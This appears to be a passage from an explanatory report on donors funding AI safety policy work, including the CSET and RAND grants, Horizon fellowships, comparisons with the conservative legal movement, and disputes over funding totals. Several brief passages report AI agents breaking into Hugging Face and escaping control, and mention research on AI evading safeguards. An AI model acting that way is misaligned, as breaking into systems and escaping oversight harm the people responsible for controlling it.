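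When discussing the conservative lawyers, he mostly passed on Teles's advice to imitators. Teles thought the worst mistake would be to copy the conservative organisations exactly. The Federalist Society succeeded because it addressed particular weaknesses of conservatives in liberal law schools, and a movement with other weaknesses would need something different. But imitators could learn from how honestly conservatives had faced their failures, as when their donors circulated Horowitz's attack on most of what they had funded. Teles also found that existing organisations and leaders had changed little, and that new organisations had brought most of the progress.

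He advised donors to fund a variety of efforts and learn from the results, without expecting much from a grand plan. He thought the conservative foundations' reliance on personal judgment could work better than precise measurement when the goal was hard to measure, such as a change in the climate of opinion. The foundations had also paid for long debates about first principles. Conservative lawyers first asked judges for restraint, and settled on reading the Constitution by its original meaning only after decades of argument.

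Finally, Teles warned that donors who try to create a network directly may leave out whatever would make people want to join it. Manne's courses and the Federalist Society's debates created networks that later helped conservatives fill government posts, but people attended because they found the discussions stimulating. Muehlhauser cautioned that the free-market movement's methods might work less well for ideas without rich beneficiaries.

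### Georgetown, RAND and other think tanks

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy granted Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. Muehlhauser was the grant's investigator, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Adjusted for inflation, this grant alone was nearly six times what Olin and other conservative foundations are known to have spent on law and economics in the late 1980s.

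Open Philanthropy expected the government to face growing demands to act on AI. It thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races, and it wanted them to have good advice before they made large decisions. CSET would write reports for policymakers and prepare its staff and students for policy jobs. Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation.

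Open Philanthropy also published its doubts. It worried that people understood advanced AI so poorly that useful advice might not yet be possible, and that CSET might draw attention to the subject and so lead to harmful early regulation. It added that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the Biden White House in 2021, but Open Philanthropy renewed its support under his successor, Dewey Murdick.

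*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, puts the renewal at $42 million. Open Philanthropy, the funder, lists a lower figure of $38.92 million over three years from August 2021, after a separate $8 million that January. On either figure, its support for CSET passed $100 million in under three years. CSET's other donors, including the Hewlett Foundation, gave little by comparison. CSET had published more than 120 reports by the time of the renewal.

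In 2022 Matheny became president of RAND, a much older and larger research organisation, and Open Philanthropy began giving RAND money to spend at his discretion. According to Open Philanthropy, he put $5.5 million from April 2023 into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a further $10.5 million that October. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records the next gift, $2.5 million for the same programme and fund.

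Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million, part of it for RAND's graduate school and a new centre on China. The $6 million listed in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* brings these gifts to $27 million. According to Open Philanthropy, Matheny also had $14 million to spend on biosecurity, including training specialists.

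The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, received smaller sums for work on AI policy. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records $5.1 million over three years from July 2022, and Good Ventures lists a later three-year grant of $8.3 million.

### How the Horizon fellowships work

The Horizon fellowships grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch the think tank, recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and he knew of few programmes that could train them. Open Philanthropy agreed to try out a fellowship, which Zwetsloot ran before he had his own nonprofit.

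The trial cost $2,869,940 for 15 fellows in 2022, or about $191,000 each, including the costs of running the programme. Open Philanthropy lists ten fellows placed at think tanks and other nonprofits, three at federal agencies and two in the Senate. Zwetsloot then set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service as an independent organisation. It spent $2.66 million in its first year and found some other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

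Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the terms for the next cohort. An engineer with five years' experience who won a place would train part-time, mostly from home, from January to March 2027, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May she would approach the offices where she wanted to work. Horizon would introduce her and prepare her for interviews, but she would decide where to apply and each office would decide whether to take her. Nearly all fellows find a placement.

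That summer she starts full-time work for a senator. Horizon pays her a salary of $130,000 and another $17,000 in place of benefits, while the senator's staff direct her work. After a year she may be able to renew for a second. Horizon reports that more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government.

The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* explains that Senate Rule 38 forbids private gifts of money or services in support of official business. Fellowships are allowed if they mainly serve the fellow's education. The supervising senator decides whether they do. Our engineer would have to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The senator would have to report publicly who pays the engineer and how much, once when she starts, then every quarter, and again when she leaves.

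Horizon does not allow a fellow funded mainly by one company, individual or industry to work on issues related to that funder's interests. The rule is easy to apply when an oil company funds someone who wants to work on drilling policy, but harder when the funder is a foundation with views on AI and no product to sell. Critics who accused Horizon of a conflict of interest in 2023 interpreted "interests" more broadly than Horizon did.

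The disclosure rules have also worked badly. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog that sends its own fellows to Congress, checked the Senate's files against a list of fellows placed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* found that only 30% of those with Senate placements between 2008 and 2018 had filed both required forms. Programmes did not have to disclose their own funders, so a form could name Horizon without naming Open Philanthropy. The House required no public report. POGO's figures end four years before the first Horizon fellows started, so they don't show whether Horizon's fellows comply with the rules.

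Under a different arrangement, created by the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, federal agencies can borrow staff from state and local governments, universities and some nonprofits. The regulation that carries out the Act, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), requires a nonprofit to show the agency that one of its principal functions is to provide services such as advice, research or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The employee must have worked at the nonprofit in a career position for at least 90 days. The employee, the nonprofit and the agency then sign an agreement for up to two years, which they may extend by two more.

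The agency and the nonprofit negotiate who pays. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the federal government's personnel office, the agency may cover all, some or none of the cost. A nonprofit can therefore keep paying an employee while she works inside a government department. She is subject to federal conflict-of-interest laws there and may lead a project, but she may not rate or discipline federal employees. Under the guidance, agencies should not use the Act to help people change careers, or offer permanent posts to the staff they borrow. These limits fit badly with a fellowship meant to start careers in government, and the Act may not cover every Horizon fellow at an agency. Open Philanthropy originally expected to pay some fellows directly and others through a think tank or partner, depending on what the host required.

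*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes the 1970 Act as the law that lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in agencies. This appears to be a mistake, because the regulation lists executive agencies, courts and some legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not the offices of senators or representatives. Senate or House rules govern fellowships in those offices.

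### How far the study guided the grants

The best evidence that the precedents mattered is Muehlhauser's career. After studying the earlier donors, he wrote in 2017 that AI was the area where Open Philanthropy would most likely apply the lessons soon. He presumably remembered that research when he later investigated the launch grant to CSET and recommended several of the gifts to RAND.

The link from the conservative legal movement to any particular grant is much weaker. Open Philanthropy's published case for CSET mentions neither the movement nor Muehlhauser's study. Its plan for the fellowships names three comparable programmes: the science association's fellowships, TechCongress, which places technology specialists in Congress, and the Scoville Fellowship, for work on peace and security. None of these is conservative, and Zwetsloot traced his idea to his trouble hiring people. The resemblance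 between the networks doesn't establish a link either, because if think tanks and fellowships are the obvious methods, as Muehlhauser found, a donor could choose them without knowing about the conservative legal movement.

Some of the grants fit Teles's advice. CSET and Horizon were new organisations, and the gifts to RAND relied on personal trust in Matheny. Open Philanthropy was also willing to let many grants fail as long as a few succeeded greatly, an approach it called "hits-based" giving. But it had explained that approach publicly in 2016, before Muehlhauser's study came out.

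In other ways Open Philanthropy did the opposite of what Teles recommended. It put $55 million into one untested think tank, CSET, instead of spreading its bets. Horizon also tries directly to place people in government, which the Federalist Society did as a by-product of its debates. These choices may not be mistakes, because the society could wait decades for its students to become judges, while Open Philanthropy expected AI policy to matter much sooner. Bioethics is probably a closer precedent for CSET, since donors there also paid for experts before officials knew they would need them.

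### Technical training, law and journalism

The network also trains people for technical research. ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS) pairs new researchers with experienced mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, including at AI companies. BlueDot Impact runs online courses for beginners and had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Open Philanthropy has funded both.

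Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade their safeguards. Coefficient Giving gave it $36 million in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the breach. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that work like Redwood's would clearly not exist without donors, and that governments might later hire the people who do it as regulators.

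The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) does legal research, advises governments and runs fellowships and events. LawAI (2026) reports that its core staff grew from 20 to 28 during 2025 and that applications for its seasonal research fellowship were 9.5 times the previous year's. Its director gave legal advice to the European Union's AI Office on a code of practice for general-purpose AI. LawAI does not list litigation among its main activities, so it resembles the early law and economics centres more than the conservative law firms. In a recent essay, two of its scholars advise governments to avoid overregulating for now but quickly build the institutions and legal powers they may need later.

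The Tarbell fellowships support reporters who cover AI and place them in established newsrooms. As at Horizon, an outside organisation helps pay for the work while the host directs it.

These organisations often work together. In August 2026 LawAI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which had hosted one of the first Horizon fellows, held an event in response to recent escapes by AI agents. A member of Congress gave the main speech. The panel included Helen Toner, CSET's executive director and a former Open Philanthropy analyst, and one of LawAI's managing directors, who called for mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

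### The donors and what they give

Coefficient Giving is on track to give away about $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith, roughly twice its total for 2025. AI safety may account for about half of the 2026 total, and the rest goes to global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and other causes. The figures below are rough estimates from grant lists and donors' announcements, and some of them overlap because some donors give through others.

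| Donor | Source of the money | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million in published grants | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Mostly donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
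| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about three-quarters of the listed money in 2025. The 2026 column is less certain. For example, the Longview estimate doubles the figure for its first six months, and the OpenAI Foundation's total includes funding for work on cybersecurity and on AI's effects on young people.

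The donors also have different goals. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, off-switches and rules that would make developers liable for harm. Schmidt Sciences funds both academic safety research and work to make AI more capable.

Even with this growth, AI safety philanthropy is much smaller than climate philanthropy. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that donors had spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024.

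Coefficient Giving considers its dominance a weakness. It wants other donors to correct its blind spots, and admits that it was slow to increase its funding for technical safety research when advances in AI made that work more useful. People also judge policy groups by who funds them. A conservative group gains credibility from conservative donors, and some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI are a poor fit for Good Ventures. Many grantees also want less than half of their money to come from any one donor. Under that limit, each new dollar from another donor lets Good Ventures give about one more.

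Coefficient Giving also sought other donors and was advising more than 20 people who gave significant sums to AI safety. It usually recommended grants and let the donors choose, which is closer to the Democracy Alliance's method than to the Koch seminars' method.

The mix of donors may soon change. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public, and Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the sales could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give about $37 billion annually, more than 18 times Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026. Nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, but Berger said he had "basically no idea" how large it might become, because that depends on many individual donors.

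## What journalists, scholars and officials compare the AI safety network to, 2023–2026

Muehlhauser compared AI safety funding to the conservative legal movement in 2017, when much of today's network did not yet exist. Few people seem to have made that comparison in print since. Critics and allies more often liken the network to groups such as the pro-Israel lobby, the nuclear safety community, the climate movement or a cult.

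### Why Koch's name seldom comes up

Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and Campos and Schiff's study of the sector do not mention Koch, the Federalist Society or the Olin Foundation. The closest comparison after Muehlhauser's came from a centre-right policy researcher who entered a 2022 essay contest for critics of effective altruism. He had been involved, at least loosely, in the libertarian movement and in law and economics. Effective altruists reminded him of the libertarians of a few decades earlier, a small group of rational, academic people with very rich backers.

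He meant this largely as a warning. Libertarian donors had built think tanks and grassroots groups across the country, yet he thought the Republican Party was probably less libertarian than when he was growing up. The federal rulebook had passed 180,000 pages. He gave more credit to law and economics, which he said had helped deregulate trucking, railways and airlines and had spread cost-benefit analysis, though he noted that agencies do this analysis for only a few of their rules. He advised effective altruists to seek allies among moderates in both parties and to remember that institutions can last without having much influence.

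His measures were crude. A page count can't show how long the rulebook would have been without the libertarians, and it would not have reflected the campaign against *Chevron*, which succeeded two years later. But his is the only one of these comparisons that focuses on how little the older networks may have achieved.

Koch opposes the AI safety network. *In DC a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 report, lists him as part of a loose campaign against strict AI safety rules. IBM and Meta led the campaign, and the chip company Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also took part. The campaigners argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. Opponents can organise in the same way, so Koch's position doesn't weaken the structural comparison. It may help explain why conservative critics of AI safety,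 who are on his side on this issue, don't use his name as an insult.

### Politico's investigation of the Horizon fellowships

Brendan Bordelon's investigation appeared in October 2023, while Congress was deciding how to regulate AI. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Bordelon found that each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Photographs showed at least two of the fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI that September. Others worked for committees in both chambers and for the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

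Open Philanthropy's website said fellows would help draft legislation and educate members of Congress. The offices described more modest work. Young's fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology, and a fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Bordelon had good evidence of who paid the fellows and where they worked, but he did not identify a provision that a fellow had written to suit a donor.

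His most revealing document came from RAND. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher there, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was unfinished.

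Open Philanthropy's grant to RAND for AI work dates from the same month. The grant probably did not prompt the proposal, which had reached dozens of staff by 19 April. But voters could not have known that a researcher at a think tank with this funding was circulating a plan to license the industry, and that is a fair complaint even if the plan was good.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, compared the fellowships with the influence network of the former Google executive Eric Schmidt. He called it "the same playbook", which he described as "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". He thought Congress might pass only one major law on AI. He mainly worried that the donors' allies might persuade it to concentrate on future catastrophes and neglect the bias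 and misinformation that existing systems produced.

The comparison with Schmidt's method fits reasonably well, since both donors paid for expertise that the government lacked. The method is therefore not unique to conservatives or effective altruists. Schmidt's philanthropy has since become one of the larger funders of AI safety research, so the two networks now partly overlap.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about secrecy. He asked readers to imagine that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby, had used a seemingly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. He suspected that Horizon served to hide the fellows' connection to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies, and he wanted full disclosure.

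Open Philanthropy disclosed its role by publishing both the grant and a description of the fellowship. But the Senate's forms could omit that role, so Skaggs's comparison works better as a criticism of the disclosure rules than as evidence that Open Philanthropy hid its involvement.

Tim Stretton of POGO, the watchdog that had criticised the Senate's record-keeping, made the most serious charge, calling the fellowships a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy, their funder, had financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws from which its backers might gain. He also described the fellowships as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress, which overstates the evidence because Open Philanthropy is a foundation with ties to AI companies, not an AI company itself.

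Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their views on AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon was now independent of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from there. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He called the suggestion that funders or grantees sought financial gain "misguided". Both men pointed out that fellows in Congress are also paid by other organisations, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

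Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot's denial may well be accurate, because a programme with this reputation will attract people who share its founder's concerns without screening anyone. Manne's course for judges had tilted slightly towards Republican appointees in the same way.

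Other reporters soon covered the same network. A week later, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, described several new groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, some of which wanted limits on the development of advanced models. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an AI and biosecurity researcher complained that policymakers had come to believe in extreme risks through repetition and had skipped the research into whether those risks exist. The researcher spoke anonymously for fear of losing funding. One unnamed source is weak evidence, but relying on a few donors can make researchers afraid to speak openly, and grant records would never show that fear.

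The critics in Bordelon's reporting were also organising. In late September 2023 the ACLU, the consumer group Public Citizen and others held a briefing on Capitol Hill about how existing AI systems harm civil rights. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought her side was losing to a movement that was richer, more uniform in its beliefs and better coordinated, which is much the same as what conservatives said about liberal lawyers in the 1970s.

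### An elite project or a mass movement

Scholars have been more interested in what kind of movement AI safety is than in who paid for which fellow. Campos and Schiff briefly compare it with the nuclear safety and open-source communities, but say much more about the movements it does not resemble. Climate and animal campaigners presented their causes early on as social problems, so ordinary people could protest or eat less meat. The first AI safety researchers presented theirs as a technical problem in advanced computer science, to which most people cannot contribute.

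Campos and Schiff think this choice had drawbacks. The animal welfare campaigner Henry Spira had little money, but he won changes from large companies by threatening their reputations with advertisements and demonstrations while negotiating with their staff in private. Movements with a public following may also benefit from what sociologists call the radical flank effect, in which extreme activists make moderate ones look like reasonable partners. But extreme activists can also discredit the moderates, and scholars still debate how often the effect helps. AI safety had too few activists to try this approach. Relying on a few donors was also dangerous, as became clear in 2022 when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and his large philanthropic fund shut down.

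Many people building advanced AI were friends or colleagues of people in the AI safety field, which Campos and Schiff compare to oil executives socialising with environmental activists. These ties helped persuade the heads of the leading AI companies to sign a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. They may also have made funders reluctant to support work that the companies would find hostile. Meanwhile, the field failed to work with AI ethics researchers, who shared many of its aims.

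On this account, AI safety in 2023 had more in common with the conservative legal movement than with the Koch network as a whole. Law and economics and the Federalist Society also reached a small number of educated people and needed no mass following. Koch's donors funded similar work but added Americans for Prosperity, which had paid state directors and volunteers. The parallel follows from Campos and Schiff's division between elite projects and mass movements, though they don't draw it themselves.

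People who want AI safety to become a mass movement usually look to environmentalism. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the scientist Erik Hoel's advice to copy climate activists, whose method he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". It also credits the climate movement with connecting distant dangers to immediate ones such as traffic pollution. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* cautions that environmentalism was once broadly popular in the United States but became very partisan, and then got fewer of its policies enacted. AI Impacts also warns against learning too much from one case, which applies equally to relying on the conservative legal movement.

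Others think a mass movement would be a mistake. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that movements struggle to change specific demands once they commit to them, because supporters see any change as betrayal. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog in his *quick takes*, credits most concrete progress to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, and gives export controls on chips and the European code of practice as arguable examples. He had funded such work as a grant-maker, so he had reason to rate it highly. But he accepts that many of these people first became interested through public writing about AI risk.

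In a 2024 paper, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors describe the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what is true. They examine four activities through which it produces its ideas: online forums with career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the same books and forums as its other members, chooses a career on their advice and takes a job at an AI company. In her spare time she reads safety papers written by people who took the same path. Each step is voluntary, and together they lead her to share the community's assumptions and pass them on.

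This resembles Teles's account of the Federalist Society. But the society made its students argue with liberal professors, while the student in this example could progress far without meeting a serious opponent. Ahmed and her co-authors deliberately leave other communities out of their study, so it can't establish whether AI safety is unusually closed. Most academic fields also have their own forums, prizes and favoured careers.

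### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to turn the public against AI (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). The name adapts "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's phrase for the arms companies and generals who benefited from high military spending. Sacks named Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried among the funders and called their grants "propaganda money".

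Sacks cited a survey as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI would do more good than harm, compared with only 39% of Americans. The survey does not show what caused the difference. Stanford University's AI Index, which publicised the figures, reported similarly low ones for Canada and the Netherlands, where fellowships in Washington are unlikely to be the cause. China also differs from the United States in its media, government and recent economic growth.

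Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors worried about extinction. He argued that one would expect these fears to match more closely if the donors had manufactured the public's, and that a risk does not become imaginary because rich people believe in it. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and thought AI had enormous potential benefits.

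Adelstein's first point was stronger in 2025 than it is now. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The public had come to share the donors' main concern, but there were obvious causes besides their grants. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, and in September a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon reached a huge audience. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes the public's alarm on learning that leading researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 20%.

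The Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism by name. In mid-September, the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth condemned the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called its ideology dangerous. Forlini describes these attacks as a way to discredit concern about AI before it led to legislation. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just issued loud public warnings, and Trump had rejected an international slowdown.

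Critics in Politico had asked who paid the network's fellows and whether voters could find out. The officials instead criticised a belief, calling effective altruism un-American, and that criticism would apply just as well to a researcher who had never received a grant.

### A tool of the industry or its enemy

Other critics think the donors are helping AI companies. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis 2026) treats the movement as a justification for the oligarchy that Silicon Valley's richest people wanted anyway. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier 2026), in the conservative Washington Examiner, says that Anthropic's allies back the organisations warning the public. *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (Nafeez Ahmed 2026) accuses AI companies of invoking unproven dangers to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Dossier's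 *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* complains that Tarbell's fellowships pay for frightening news stories.

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes almost the opposite accusation to Sacks's. Sacks sees the movement as a threat to American AI, while Williams thinks it has grown too close to the companies to oppose them and wants people he calls humanists to take the lead. Each could be right about part of the movement, because some effective altruists work for AI companies and others campaign for a halt. They can't both be right about the whole movement, and critics who treat its hundreds of organisations as one actor have to ignore the disagreement among them.

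Comparisons with religion also group people who warn about AI with people who build it. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal 2026) applies the word "cult" to everyone who expects AI to surpass human intelligence, including investors who want to build it as fast as possible. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, the journalist Josh Marshall uses a more neutral name, the "REL nexus", for rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists. He finds them both among the people developing AI and among those warning about it. His term identifies a shared culture but provides little information about the donors, who may or may not have created that culture.

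In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander disputes the claim that AI companies invented the danger. He points out that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

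The AI Impacts survey is good evidence against a corporate plot, but weaker evidence against the claim that donors spread the concern, because academics read research that donors pay for. AI Impacts has also received grants from Open Philanthropy. Still, the donors did not employ most of the respondents, who knew enough about AI to reject a weak argument.

Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog on AI companies, argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that industry insiders and political groups promoted the story of a bought-and-paid-for campaign after Coxon's resignation. He concedes that many well-funded groups are working to publicise AI risks and that they deserve scepticism. He holds their critics to the same standard but does not refute the charge against them.

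### The Stanford Review's case for coordination

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), which alleges that that year's alarm about AI was a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Wang connects OpenAI's July security incident, Coxon's resignation and *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research.

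OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two days later the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another AI bill. The letter followed on 28 July. Wang notes that Anthropic ranks high on the lists of both congressmen's campaign contributors. But a company can't legally give its own money to a federal candidate, so these lists count gifts from its employees and any political committee it runs. Lieu had already called for regulation of advanced AI in 2023.

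Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, which acknowledged their help. Wang connects them to effective altruism through their leaders and funders. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the effective altruists' forum since 2015, spoke at one of their conferences in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, once worked for an institute that promotes technological progress and gave to a super PAC that got most of its money from a group Anthropic funds. Encode's backers include the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

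These links show that the letter's organisers moved in effective altruist circles, but not that they planned the campaign in advance. To show that, Wang would need evidence such as a message, a draft or a budget from before 21 July. Bankman-Fried's fund closed in 2022, more than a year before Hedley joined Longview, so its grant has no obvious bearing on a letter in 2026. Every open letter takes coordination, and this one, which had 1,300 signatures, named the groups that provided it.

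Wang's method would also, oddly, tie the Stanford Review to the network it was investigating. Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper as a student. According to Campos and Schiff, he was also the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on extinction risks from AI, and the first investor in the AI company DeepMind.

### What Weiss-Blatt's map adds up

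Sacks took his $1 billion figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications scholar who has spent years mapping organisations concerned with extreme AI risks. In October 2026 she published a new map with a total of $2.879 billion. That total combines grants already made, transfers between organisations and projections of future giving, which measure different things.

Adding up transfers can count the same dollar more than once. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a fund, the fund passes $6 million to a training programme, and the programme pays $2 million to young researchers. The three payments add up to $18 million, although the donor gave only $10 million. A map of all three is still useful because it shows how the money moved.

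Weiss-Blatt's earlier totals had a related problem. In a post preserved in *Test Information Space*, she added $665 million for the Future of Life Institute to two of them, raising one from $500 million to about $1.1 billion and the other from $883 million to about $1.5 billion. Nearly all of the $665 million came from one cryptocurrency gift in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. The institute can spend such a gift over many years, so adding its full value to other donors' grants mixes savings with spending.

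A rough check suggests how much the projections matter. Open Philanthropy had made about $330 million in AI grants by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. Coefficient Giving's figures imply between $450 million and $750 million from all donors in 2024, and the largest donors gave about $535 million in 2025:

$$330 + (450 \text{ to } 750) + 535 \approx \$1.3 \text{ to } \$1.6 \text{ billion}$$

This omits other donors' gifts before 2024. The same donors' plans for 2026 add roughly $1.75 billion, with some overlap. Weiss-Blatt's total is therefore plausible for everything given or expected by the end of 2026, but more than half of it would fall in 2026. Money that donors had not yet given in 2025 can't explain why Americans distrusted AI that year.

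Other totals stretch further into the future:

| Total | What it includes | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, Weiss-Blatt's corrected totals | Grants, plus $665 million received by one institute | Mixes savings with spending |
| $2.879 billion, Weiss-Blatt's 2026 map | Past grants, transfers and projections | May count money twice, or before donors give it |
| $43 billion, from the Bull Moose Project | $5.9 billion spent and $37.8 billion pledged | About 86% is still to come |

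The last figure comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative group Bull Moose Project on effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic. Even the $5.9 billion is far more than the AI safety grants in the check above, so much of it presumably went to other causes. Smith puts Coefficient Giving's total since 2011 at $7 billion for all causes, including global health and animal welfare. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that the larger sums also depend on the planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI.

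Weiss-Blatt's maps are most useful for showing how many organisations share a few funders. A reporter who sees three groups endorse the same bill can check whether one donor supports all of them. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the whole ecosystem is "a top down one", not a grassroots movement. The funding partly supports this, since many of the groups could not operate at their present size without money from Moskovitz and Tuna. But as Adelstein noted of an earlier map, hundreds of separate university labs, nonprofits and blogs may use similar language without coordinating.

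To show that a donor controls a group, a researcher would need to know how much of the group's budget came from that donor and whether the group changed its position when the donor wanted it to. Washington Post reporters established Koch's share of the budgets of the law firms behind *Loper Bright*, but even with tax records and interviews with insiders, they could not show that his money had changed any justice's vote.

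## Election spending on AI and the opposing donors, 2025–2026

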